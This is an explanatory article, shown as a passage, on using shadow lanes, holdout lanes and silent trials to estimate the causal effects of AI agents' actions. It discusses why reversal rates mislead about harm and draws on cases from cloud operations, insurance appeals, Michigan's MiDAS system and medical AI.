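# Shadow and Holdout Lanes: Estimating What Would Have Happened Without an AI Agent's Action

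## What are shadow and holdout lanes, and what do they estimate?

Shadow lanes and holdout lanes are two ways of running an AI agent so that its operator can estimate what the agent's actions change. An AI agent here is software that decides on actions, such as restarting a server, refunding a customer or merging code, and carries them out without waiting for a person's approval. In a shadow lane, the operator logs every action the agent decides on and executes none of them. In a holdout lane, the operator withholds a random share of the actions and executes the rest. Operators use these lanes because a working agent's logs record what happened after each action, but not what would have happened without it.

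### One case, two outcomes

For example, an operations agent might watch a fleet of servers and propose a restart when it predicts that a server is about to fail. A *proposal* is an action that the agent has decided on and would execute if allowed. The operator records the proposal before anything else happens. The outcome is 1 if customers suffer an outage in the next 24 hours and 0 if they do not.

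Each proposal then has two possible outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome if the restart goes ahead, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. (The number in brackets shows whether the restart is executed, not whether there is an outage.) The effect of restarting this server is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if the restart prevents an outage, +1 if it causes one, and 0 if it makes no difference. The operator sees only one of the two outcomes. The other is the *counterfactual outcome*, the one the server would have had under the option not taken. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) named the inability to observe both outcomes the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. More logging cannot recover the missing outcome, because it never occurred.

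*Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts server failures in Microsoft's Azure cloud and chooses an action to prevent them. The paper includes a real case close to the server example, the timeline of a server that nobody acted on. At 18:00 on 14 March, the server's predicted chance of failing was 0.7, and it hosted 16 virtual machines (VMs, the rented computers that customers use). It crashed at 01:09 on 16 March, taking 17 VMs offline, including one added since the prediction. Levy and colleagues write that a preventive action could have spared customers the disruption. That is plausible, since a later diagnosis pointed to a faulty disk. But it is an inference, because the timeline shows only Y(0), the outcome without action, and Y(1) was never observed.

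It also shows how much the result depends on the definition of the outcome. The crash came 31 hours after the prediction, so with a 24-hour window this server would have counted as "no outage". A day is convenient for an example but probably too short for a failing disk. Narya uses windows of 10 to 30 days, depending on how long the action takes to play out.

Levy and colleagues start the clock at the decision rather than the action, because some actions take time to begin and servers can fail in the meantime. Starting it at the action would exclude those failures for slow actions but count failures in the same period for instant ones. In the server example, the clock runs for 24 hours from the proposal, whether or not a restart follows.

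### From one server to an average

Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume enough stability that an earlier observation can stand in for the missing outcome. For example, if this server gave the same warning last month and survived with no intervention, we assume it would have survived today. Much everyday reasoning and laboratory science relies on this assumption, but it is untestable, and in a large computer system it is often doubtful. Levy and colleagues give the example of a processor that lowers its clock frequency. The drop can be a sign of imminent failure, but a system update may also lower the frequency to save energy. Observations from before such an update are unreliable for predicting which servers will fail after it.

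The other way is to give up on the single server and ask about many. The *average effect* is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the mean over proposals of the same kind. The step from the left side to the right is elementary algebra, but the method depends on it. The left side needs both outcomes of the same server. The right side needs only two means, and these can come from different servers, provided that each set is representative of the proposals as a whole.

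The average effect is a net figure, so it can be favorable even when the action harms some cases. Suppose, for illustration, that someone could see both outcomes for 1,000 servers that an agent proposed to restart. Of these, 80 would fail only if left alone, 20 would fail only if restarted (perhaps because they do not come back up), 20 would fail either way, and 880 would survive either way. Restarting all of them would result in 40 outages and leaving all of them alone would result in 100, so the average effect is 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06, or six fewer outages per hundred proposals. The average would be the same if restarts saved 60 servers and harmed none. An experiment that records only one outcome per server cannot distinguish the two situations.

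The missing quantity is the mean of Y(0) among only the cases in which the agent intended to act. This restriction matters because the agent picks servers that look unwell, and the effect of restarting those is a poor guide to the effect of restarting servers at random. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), quantities of this type, in which an agent intends one action and a different one takes place, cannot in general be computed from any combination of passive observation and controlled experiment without further assumptions about the system. An experiment that overrides the agent from the start does not reveal what the agent would have chosen. Recording the proposal before deciding whether to execute it keeps that information.

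### What each lane lets the operator see

Three routes are open to a recorded proposal.

| Lane | What the operator does with a proposal | Outcome the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Executes it | Y(1) |
| Shadow | Logs it and lets the existing process carry on | Y(0) if that process does nothing; otherwise the outcome of that process |
| Holdout | Withholds it, after a random draw | Y(0), under the baseline that the operator has chosen |

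Running an agent only in the live lane gives the mean of Y(1), the outcome when the agent acts, but nothing to compare it with. If 4 percent of restarted servers have an outage within a day, the agent may be preventing many outages, or few of those servers may have been going to fail anyway.

The shadow lane has the opposite gap. It executes none of the proposals, so Y(1) is missing for all of them, and a shadow lane alone cannot produce an average effect. If nobody else is looking after the servers, the operator sees Y(0). If an on-call engineer gets the same alarms, the operator sees what happens when an engineer handles the case, and that outcome may be closer to Y(1) than to Y(0) when the engineer decides on a restart.

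A holdout lane works together with the live lane. The withheld proposals give the mean of Y(0), the executed ones give the mean of Y(1), and the difference estimates the average effect. This comparison is valid because a random draw decides which proposals are withheld. Without it, the servers that weren't restarted would be ones that a person or system chose to leave alone, presumably for a reason.

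Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, illustrate the danger with a comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78 percent of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure in 83 percent of another 350. Yet surgery did better among patients with small stones (93 versus 87 percent) and among patients with large ones (73 versus 69 percent), because doctors had given the less invasive procedure mostly to the easier cases. An agent that restarts the servers in the worst condition would bias the comparison in the other direction, making its restarts look less effective than they are. An analyst could correct for stone size because the doctors had recorded it, but a random draw also balances the differences that nobody recorded.

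### Three meanings of "without the action"

So far Y(0) has meant "no restart", which leaves open what happens instead. The *baseline* is whatever happens to a case when the agent's proposal is not carried out. Either nothing happens, a person deals with the case, or an older automatic rule does. As Holland writes, "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause." Each baseline has its own Y(0), and therefore its own average effect.

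Continue the invented figures, with 4 outages per 100 proposals when the agent's restarts go ahead:

| Baseline | Outages per 100 proposals under the baseline | Average effect of executing, per 100 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 10 | −6 |
| An on-call engineer handles the case | 5 | −1 |
| An older rule moves customers to another server | 3 | +1 |

The agent looks very useful compared with inaction, slightly useful compared with the engineer and mildly harmful compared with the rule. These results don't contradict each other, because each row compares the same agent on the same servers with a different alternative. The top row shows whether restarts do any good at all, but deciding whether to hand the job to the agent requires the row for whoever does the job now.

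Narya uses both kinds of comparison. One of its possible actions, NoOp, is to do nothing, and Levy and colleagues call it the baseline for measuring the benefits of prediction and action. Their headline result, 26 percent fewer VM interruptions on average, instead compares Narya with the static rule that Azure followed before. That rule blocked new VMs from the suspect server, tried to move the existing ones, waited seven days, forced out any that remained and sent the machine for repair. The 26 percent is therefore the gain from choosing actions better than a fixed rule did, and the gain over leaving suspect servers alone could be larger or smaller.

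Published figures do not always come with a baseline. In *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues present the system that has built on Narya since 2024 and credit it with reducing reboots "by over 36%". They write that it "further" reduces reboots, which suggests a comparison with the earlier systems, but they do not state the comparison explicitly.

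A baseline can also change without anyone deciding to change it. tianpan.co's *The Missing Arm* (2026), an engineering blog post, uses a hypothetical example to show how this happens to AI features in consumer products. A team gives a new feature to half of its users, sees engagement rise by 4 percent and releases it to everyone. From then on, each experiment compares an old prompt with a new one. Eighteen months later, the users, the product and the model have all changed, but nobody has retested the product with the feature off. The baseline has shifted from no feature to the previous version of the feature, yet people still quote the 4 percent.

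### Where the lanes come from, and what others call them

The ideas are older than AI agents and come from several fields. Software teams have long released new versions in stages, and *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026), a personal blog post, recommends treating agents the same way, starting them in "zero-impact execution" and promoting them only on measured results. One blog post is thin evidence for this history. The control group comes from medicine. According to the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the control group's experience tells researchers what would have happened to patients without the test treatment, or with a different treatment known to be effective. These are again two different baselines, and the guidance separates placebo and no-treatment controls from controls that receive another active drug. Medicine also has its own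 shadow lane, the silent trial, in which a model runs in the background while clinicians decide without seeing its output (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, *AI as an intervention*, 2025). In online advertising, Bottou and colleagues describe the routine form of the holdout, in which the company splits users at random and shows the control group pages from the unmodified system.

The terminology is inconsistent because these methods come from so many fields. "Lane" is a convenient but nonstandard word for a route that a proposal can take. Engineers may call a shadow lane a "dry run" and the cases in a holdout a "control group". Even within medicine, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as names for the same thing. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial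 intelligence*, which found 75 relevant studies among 891 articles, reports wide variance in terminology and in how the studies describe and justify such trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) also reports huge variation in how researchers run these trials and what they measure. Readers who see the term "silent trial" therefore still need to check what the researchers did.

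GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of Agentic Workflows, which lets coding agents sort incoming issues, analyze failed tests and update documentation, on 11 June 2026. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a setting in which the agent completes its analysis, but the system skips every write and shows the user a preview of what the agent would have created. This is a shadow lane, although GitHub does not call it one. The setting can apply to one type of action at a time, so the same agent can have its code changes in the shadow lane and its comments in the live lane.

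GitHub's *Safe Rollout* then uses "shadow evaluation" in a different sense, for a test in which the agent makes real writes to a safe target outside production. The test checks whether the write path works, including permissions and the handling of simultaneous changes, and can reveal that a restart command fails or runs twice. It yields no Y(1) for the production server, since nobody restarted that server. One rule in the same guidance applies to every lane: teams that want to compare predictions with later events should save each prediction at decision time rather than reconstruct it from logs afterwards.

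## Why does an action that nobody reversed not count as a beneficial one?

An operator who runs an agent only in the live lane has no comparison group, but can still measure the share of the agent's actions that people later reversed. A *reversal* is anything that undoes an action, such as a server rollback, a revert of merged code, an engineer's override or a successful appeal. If people reversed 2 percent of the actions, it doesn't follow that the other 98 percent were beneficial, because some harmful actions are never reversed and many harmless ones achieve nothing.

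### A thousand restarts with the truth filled in

This example returns to the agent that restarts servers, with new invented figures. The agent restarted 1,000 servers, and we assume we know the true effect of each restart, which no operator could see. Seventy restarts prevented an outage, 40 caused one and 890 made no difference. Engineers undid 20 of the restarts by returning the server to its earlier state. Undoing a restart ends any outage it caused, but the outage still happened, so the restart still counts as harmful.

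| True effect of the restart | Restarts | Undone | Left standing | Share of those left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented an outage | 70 | 0 | 70 | 7.1% |
| Caused an outage | 40 | 15 | 25 | 2.6% |
| Made no difference | 890 | 5 | 885 | 90.3% |
| All restarts | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 100% |

The operator sees only the totals in the bottom row. They show that 98 percent of the restarts were not reversed, but only about 7 percent of those did any good.

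Better detection of harm would barely change this. If the engineers had caught all 40 harmful restarts, 955 would have stood, and 885 of those (93 percent) would still have been needless. A second agent might make 1,000 restarts that never prevent an outage, with 40 causing one and 960 making no difference. If its engineers also undid 15 harmful restarts and five harmless ones, its reversal rate would be the same 2 percent. The first agent prevents 30 more outages than it causes, a net effect that a randomized holdout could measure, while the second causes 40 and prevents none. The reversal rate cannot distinguish the two agents because engineers have no reason to undo a helpful restart and little reason to undo a needless one.

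The general formula needs three quantities. Let h be the share of actions that do harm, d the chance that someone reverses a harmful action, and f the chance that someone reverses an action that did no harm. By Bayes' rule,

P(harm | no reversal) = h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − f)].

In the example h = 0.04, d = 15/40 = 0.375 and f = 5/960 ≈ 0.005, which gives 0.025/0.980, or 2.6 percent. But the operator knows none of these three numbers. What the operator knows is the reversal rate,

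r = hd + (1 − h)f,

which is one equation with three unknowns. A rate of 2 percent also fits an agent that harms 200 servers in 1,000 while engineers catch a tenth of the cases and undo nothing else. In that case 18 percent of the standing restarts did harm. It equally fits an agent that harms 15 servers, all of which the engineers catch, along with five false alarms, and then no harm is left standing at all. To choose between these the operator needs d, and estimating d means finding the harmful actions that nobody reversed.

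### From harm to reversal

A harmful action is reversed only if someone notices the harm, traces it to the action, can undo it, has a reason to bother, and acts in time. Because these chances multiply, if each of the five conditions holds 82 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones hold, people reverse only 37 percent of harmful actions, about the same share as in the server example.

Health insurance has good records of how often people contest decisions. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans for people on Medicare, the US program mainly for older people, and they often require the insurer's approval before a treatment. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, 7.7 percent of the total. Only 11.5 percent of the denials were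 appealed, but 80.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. About 9 percent of all denials were therefore at least partly reversed, and the industry could truthfully report that more than 90 percent stood. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but not all of these decisions were automated, and the figures don't separate out the ones that involved AI.

The share of denials that were reversible depends on what insurers would have done with the 3.6 million that nobody appealed. If insurers would have upheld all of them, the share is the 9 percent already counted. If insurers would have reversed them at the same rate as the appealed ones, it is 81 percent. The share is probably somewhere in between, since people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal.

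The share of an insurer's denials that are reversed depends heavily on how many are appealed. At Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, 1.6 percent of denials were appealed and 51 percent of those appeals succeeded, so about 0.8 percent of its denials were reversed. (Kaiser is atypical, since it generally operates its own hospitals.) At CVS Health, 19.9 percent of denials were appealed. Kaiser had the lowest appeal success rate among the firms that KFF compared, so at least 10 percent of CVS's denials must have been reversed. That is at least twelve times Kaiser's share, and most of the difference comes from how many people appealed.

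Michigan is an unusual case because its unemployment agency went back and checked decisions that had stood. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a computer system called MiDAS to make fraud findings against claimants. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), 4,955 fraud cases from that period went through appeals, while 62,784 ended in a penalty that the claimant did not appeal. Even if every appeal had succeeded, the reversal rate would have been about 7 percent.

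Then the agency reviewed the cases without an appeal. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator. Together that is roughly 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent of the findings that had stood until then. (The 93 percent in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.)

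Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, drawing on attorneys and court documents, describes a procedure that helps explain why so few people objected. MiDAS sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that people might have had no reason to check, and gave them 10 days to answer. A letter then notified them of the fraud charge, and they had only 30 days to appeal before the system began to take money from their wages and tax refunds.

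This also weakens the guess about the insurance denials. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal only if they know about the decision and understand how to contest it. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency decisions they reviewed. Those decisions covered all kinds of cases, so the comparison is loose, but the figure is no evidence that the unappealed fraud findings were sounder than the appealed ones.

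### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent that emails a customer's details to the wrong person can delete its own copy of the message, but the recipient may already have read it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party that acted must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first requirement.

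Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes of reversibility, and put 115 of them (21.5 percent) in the least reversible class. Another 333 are in the most reversible class, which covers read-only calls. The least reversible class makes up 57 percent of the other 203. The labels are drafts, and the figures count tools, not what agents do with them. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools again with an AI assistant's help, 75 ratings matched the draft, 67 put the tool in a less reversible class, and 6 put it in a more reversible one.

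Few agent designs include any way to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of them. Some of these mechanisms restore only the agent's own memory, so even fewer can undo effects in the outside world. The survey covers research literature, so it does not show what share of deployed agents have an undo function.

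*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people relying on a recovery mechanism during real work with coding agents and similar software. Nineteen described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and the other ten were unclear. Of the 15 reports of rolling back the agent's own changes, one described a full recovery. People mostly file such reports when something has broken, so these numbers don't estimate how often recovery fails. The study also found that none of the 38 practical systems it examined offered a way to compensate for effects that an agent had already committed in an outside system. That finding depends less on who files reports.

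If people cannot undo an action, its reversal rate is zero however much harm it does. An operator who treats rarely reversed actions as safe will therefore rank sending email among the safest types of action.

### Reviewers who stop rejecting

The reversal rate works much better for merged code, because version control keeps the earlier state and a developer can usually restore it. But a bad change gets reverted only if someone notices it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling output with AI. It counted pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, while the share that reverted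 earlier ones declined slightly.

Review changed over the same period, so these two numbers alone can't establish that output doubled without a loss of quality. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still wrote around three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, and this may have caught some of what people no longer looked for, though how much is unknown.

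If f is negligible, r is close to hd. If the share of harmful changes (h) doubles while the chance of catching one (d) halves, r stays the same. The revert rate can therefore stay flat either because quality held or because quality and scrutiny fell together.

The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, so the revert share fell by about a fifth. They warn about this dilution and add that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also checked for follow-up repairs and found that in the two weeks after AI-written code was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which is about as much as such coarse measures can support.

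Approval before an action has the same weakness. A reviewer who has rejected nothing for three months may be supervising an excellent agent, or may have stopped reading the proposals. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, propose recording how long each reviewer takes to decide, how often they reject, and how often they open the evidence behind a proposal. Their warning signs are approvals within seconds, evidence that nobody opens, and a quarter without a rejection. This design is untested, but the first two signs are useful because they bear directly on d, whereas the rejection rate depends on both the reviewer's attention and the agent's quality.

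### Harmless and needless

Needless actions are harder to document than harmful ones, because people seldom complain about them. The nearest evidence again comes from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting platform GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who adopted everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents made 180 percent more commits (saved changes to the code). They worked on 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases (packaged versions for users). In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no rise in total use, measured by ratings or downloads, in the first three months after launch.

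So far, a great deal of additional code has not turned into additional software that people use. Changes that no user runs rarely need to be reverted, so measuring by revert rate would count them as successes. Demirer and colleagues do not label individual commits as needless, though. Some may be good work waiting for a human to review or release it, which is the bottleneck they propose. They also cannot tell whether the new apps were poor or users had not found them, and their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

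### Reversals that do not show harm

In the example, five of the 20 restarts that the engineers undid had caused no harm, so a quarter of the reversals were false alarms. Real reversals also often leave it unclear whether the original action was wrong. KFF points out that an insurance appeal may succeed because the first request lacked required documents, in which case the denial may have been correct given the information the insurer had.

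The Michigan reversals call for similar caution. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, in most of them the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) traces 72 percent of the reversals up to then to the practice of averaging a person's wages over a quarter to decide whether they had worked in a given week. Reviewers reversed those cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often difficult to get. Such a reversal shows that the evidence for fraud was inadequate, but doesn't establish whether the claimant committed fraud.

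Undoing an action can also cause harm. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file erased legitimate edits made after the agent's change. Removing a database table the agent had created also deleted a row added to it later, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

### What a reversal rate is good for

Counting reversals is still useful because it takes little work, can produce a result within hours, and does not require withholding any actions. If someone has confirmed that the reversed actions did harm, the count also gives a minimum number of harmful actions. The engineers in the example would then know that at least 15 of the 1,000 restarts were harmful, which may be enough reason to pause the agent.

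A rise in the reversal rate can be a useful warning. If d and f stay constant, the change in r equals (d − f) times the change in h. In the server example, a jump from 2 to 4 percent would mean that the share of harmful restarts had risen from 4 to about 9 percent. The rise is stronger evidence of more harm when it is sudden, follows a known change such as a new model version, and occurs while the mix of actions, the amount of review and the ease of undoing stay the same. A rise while reviewers are getting busier is more worrying, since overload would normally push the rate down. A fall is harder to interpret because overload could also have caused it.

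A rise in the share of decisions reversed means much less when objecting becomes easier or more common. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials that were appealed rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, while more than eight in ten appeals succeeded every year. The share of all denials that were reversed therefore rose from at most 7.5 percent to about 9 percent, and more frequent appeals are enough to explain that increase.

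Operators should also group actions by date and count each group's reversals over the same length of time, because last week's actions have had little time to go wrong and be reversed. The wait was long in Michigan, where the agency did not finish reviewing findings from 2013 to 2015 until August 2017.

An operator can do on a small scale what Michigan did and have someone examine a random sample of the actions that nobody reversed. This gives an estimate of the unreversed harm that an examiner can recognize. It works less well for needless actions. If a server is running normally a day after its restart, the examiner can't tell whether the restart saved it or it was never going to fail.

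## What can a shadow run show, and what can it not?

A shadow run avoids this problem by leaving the server alone and recording whether it fails. Over many proposals, the number of failures is an upper limit on how many the restarts could have prevented. If an engineer was also looking after the servers, the limit covers only failures that the engineer did not prevent. A shadow run shows almost nothing about the harm the restarts could have done.

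### From live input to joined outcome

A shadow run has six steps:

1. The operator copies the live input, such as an alarm and the server's recent measurements, at the moment the existing process receives it.
2. The agent reads whatever it would read in the live lane, such as error logs and the list of customers on the server.
3. A gateway between the agent and the production systems stops every write, meaning every call that would change something.
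4. The gateway logs the proposal with the time, the version of the model and its instructions, and the state of the server that the agent saw.
5. The existing process carries on, and the operator records what it did, even if it did nothing.
6. Once the outcome window has closed, a scheduled job looks up what happened to the server and attaches the result to the proposal.

Step 5 is easy to forget. Without it, an analyst can't separate the servers that nobody touched from the ones that an engineer restarted, and the two groups have different baselines. The operator should also log the alarms on which the agent proposed nothing, since otherwise nobody can count the failures the agent missed.

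*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system used for shadow runs at Stanford Health Care. When a clinician signs an order for a laboratory test, the software fetches the patient's current data, runs a model that predicts whether the result will be abnormal, and stores the prediction with the patient's identifier, the time and the data used. A second program can later find the test result and attach it to the prediction. The team ran 12 such models silently for five weeks in early 2023. Cloud computing cost less than $300, not counting the engineers, data scientists and security staff that such a system needs.

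The Stanford models only make predictions, so there were no actions to stop. For an agent that acts, the safety of the run depends on the third step. The gateway should hold the credentials, so that the agent cannot restart a server even if it decides to. If the operator only tells the agent to change nothing, the agent can still reach real systems, so the lane is live and its safety depends on the agent following the instruction.

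Some calls that look like reads also have effects. A web request can pass a customer's details to an outsider, and a heavy database query can slow the server the agent is diagnosing. Before the run, the operator can send a harmless write through the gateway and check that nothing changes.

### The most that restarts could have prevented

Suppose the operator logs 1,000 restart proposals, nobody does anything about them, and 130 of the servers have an outage within 24 hours. The mean of Y(0) is then 0.13, and the average effect is

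E[Y(1)] − 0.13.

The first term is missing, but it has to lie between 0 and 1, so the average effect lies between −0.13 and +0.87. A restart can prevent an outage only on a server that would otherwise have had one, so the restarts could have prevented at most 130 outages. They could also have caused up to 870, one on each server that survived. The limit of 130 is a useful ceiling on the benefit, but 870 is too large to be of practical use in judging harm.

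The ceiling is sometimes enough to reject an agent. Suppose a restart interrupts a server's customers for two minutes and an outage for 20. The 1,000 restarts would cause 2,000 minutes of interruption, so they would have to prevent at least 100 of the 130 outages to offset that. If engineers know that half of these outages come from broken disks, which a restart doesn't repair, the agent could prevent at most 65 and isn't worth switching on. If only 90 outages had followed the proposals, the operator could have rejected the agent without knowing what caused them.

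A high ceiling is much weaker evidence in the agent's favor. If 13 percent of the proposed servers fail, compared with 1 percent of the whole fleet, the agent is good at finding servers in trouble. But if an agent proposed restarts only for servers with broken disks, it would have a very high ceiling and its restarts would have no benefit.

The 1,000 proposals are a sample, and if the servers fail independently, a 95 percent confidence interval for the outage rate runs from about 11 to 15 percent. Some proposals may be repeats, because a shadow lane doesn't carry out the restart. The trouble continues, and the agent may propose the same restart five minutes later, whereas a real restart might have ended the alarm. A log with 1,000 entries could therefore concern only 200 servers, so the analyst should count only the first proposal in each episode.

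### When an engineer handles the case

Few operators will leave 1,000 unhealthy servers alone just to take a measurement. If an on-call engineer handles the alarms, the operator can compare the agent's choices with the engineer's. In this invented example, both choose responses to the same 1,000 alarms, but only the engineer's choices take effect.

| Agent's choice | Engineer's choice | Alarms | Outages that followed | Outcome the operator sees |
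|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Restart | 350 | 14 | Y(1) |
| Restart | Leave alone | 150 | 12 | Y(0) |
| Leave alone | Restart | 50 | 3 | Y(1) |
| Leave alone | Leave alone | 450 | 9 | Y(0) |

The agent and the engineer agree on 800 alarms, or 80 percent. The agent's accuracy may differ from this figure, because some of the 350 restarts that both chose may have been needless. The two may also make the same mistakes, particularly if developers trained the agent on engineers' past decisions.

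Agreement does limit how much would change if the agent took over. On the 800 alarms where the agent and the engineer agreed, the outcomes would be the same if the agent's restarts were like the engineer's and came at the same time. Often they would come sooner, which may be the reason for having an agent. On the 200 alarms where they disagreed, 15 outages followed the engineer's choices, so the agent's choices would have led to at most 15 fewer outages or 185 more. An agent that always agreed with the engineer could not reduce outages, though it might be cheaper.

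The same data are a poor guide to how restarts compare with doing nothing. The engineer left the server alone after 150 of the agent's 500 proposals, and 8 percent of those servers, or 12, had an outage. That rate may not apply to the other 350, because the engineer presumably restarted the servers that looked worse, perhaps because of something that no log contains. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of those 350 could have failed if left alone, so the total without restarts is between 12 and 362 outages.

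Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, examine this difficulty, in which existing decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases them, and the defendants whom judges release are not a random sample. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, traces the core of the problem to the data, which come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

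Selective labels can also make a good agent look bad. If the agent predicts an outage and the engineer prevents it by restarting the server, an analyst who scores the agent by later outages will count its correct warning as a false alarm. Corbin and colleagues describe the same effect in live medical models, where a warning can prompt treatment that prevents the predicted harm and so makes the warning look wrong.

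Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a remedy called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose two engineers receive similar alarms, and one leaves 90 of every 100 servers alone while the other leaves 80. The operator knows what happened to all 90 servers that the first engineer left alone. The agent ranks these by risk, and the analyst sets aside the ten riskiest as if the agent had restarted them. If fewer of the remaining 80 failed than of the 80 the second engineer left alone, the agent's ranking worked better than the second engineer's additional restarts. This comparison is valid only if the two engineers face similar alarms. It also tests only the choice of which servers to leave alone, so the effect of restarting the others remains unknown.

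### What silent trials find

Silent trials, medicine's version of the shadow run, are good at finding faults that a test on old data misses. In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney as higher risk than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

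The model had an AUC of 0.90 on images set aside from the original data. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, and it labeled every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger, and the mix of left and right kidneys was different, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The team had trained the model on JPEGs, and the new images were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.85.

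Kwong and colleagues found the fix by working on those same images, so their second silent trial is better evidence. In that trial, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.91 on 711 kidneys. The original test could hardly have exposed the fault, because its images were a random fifth of the same dataset used for training.

Even the 0.91 figure measures agreement with surgeons' decisions, because the team counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had an operation to relieve the obstruction. If surgeons operate on some infants who would have recovered without surgery, the model's predictions of those operations still count as correct.

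The Stanford models had a milder version of the same problem. All 12 had an AUC 0.01 to 0.08 lower on live patients than on archived ones. Corbin and colleagues suggest that patients and practices may have changed, that the archive and the live records may not have matched exactly, and that some archived data may not have been available at prediction time.

The last of these is a particular danger for teams that replay production traffic, which means feeding stored requests to a new model before its release. Replay lets a team run months of requests in a short time, send each one to both the old and new models, and read only the cases where the two differ. But a stored support ticket may include the note someone added after solving the problem, and a new model that reads the note will look better than it is. A live shadow run avoids this because nobody has written the note yet. Stored conversations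 are also a problem because the customer's second message replies to what the old model wrote.

Published silent trials concentrate on these technical questions. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that the vast majority of papers report AUC and similar measures. Far fewer check the model's outputs against the actual clinical condition of patients at the trial site, and those that do vary greatly in how thoroughly they check. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) treats shadow evaluations as a bridge between development and use, separate from studies of live systems, and finds limited direct evidence from live use.

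Adelaide University reports that McCradden, whose project is developing guidance for silent trials, wants them to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI. The kidney model is a good argument for this, because nobody should use a model on patients before checking that it can read their files. But passing a silent trial is weak evidence that patients will be better off. Corbin and colleagues recommend using silent trials for the final decision to deploy, but they still regard the model's causal effect on outcomes as the ultimate test.

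### Outcomes that arrive too late

A shadow run has to last long enough for the outcomes to occur. This requirement limited the study by Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. For two months in 2024, seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran software on 13,802 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested, and hid the results from staff. The software can detect 124 kinds of finding, and the team wanted to choose which should move an X-ray up the radiologist's queue.

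Two months was too short to find out which patients had lung cancer, so the team tested the software on 1,282 earlier patients with confirmed cancer. At the chosen settings, it flagged 96 percent of them. The team then assumed that 1 percent of the new X-rays showed cancer and estimated from this that the software would leave 79 percent of the cancer-free ones unflagged.

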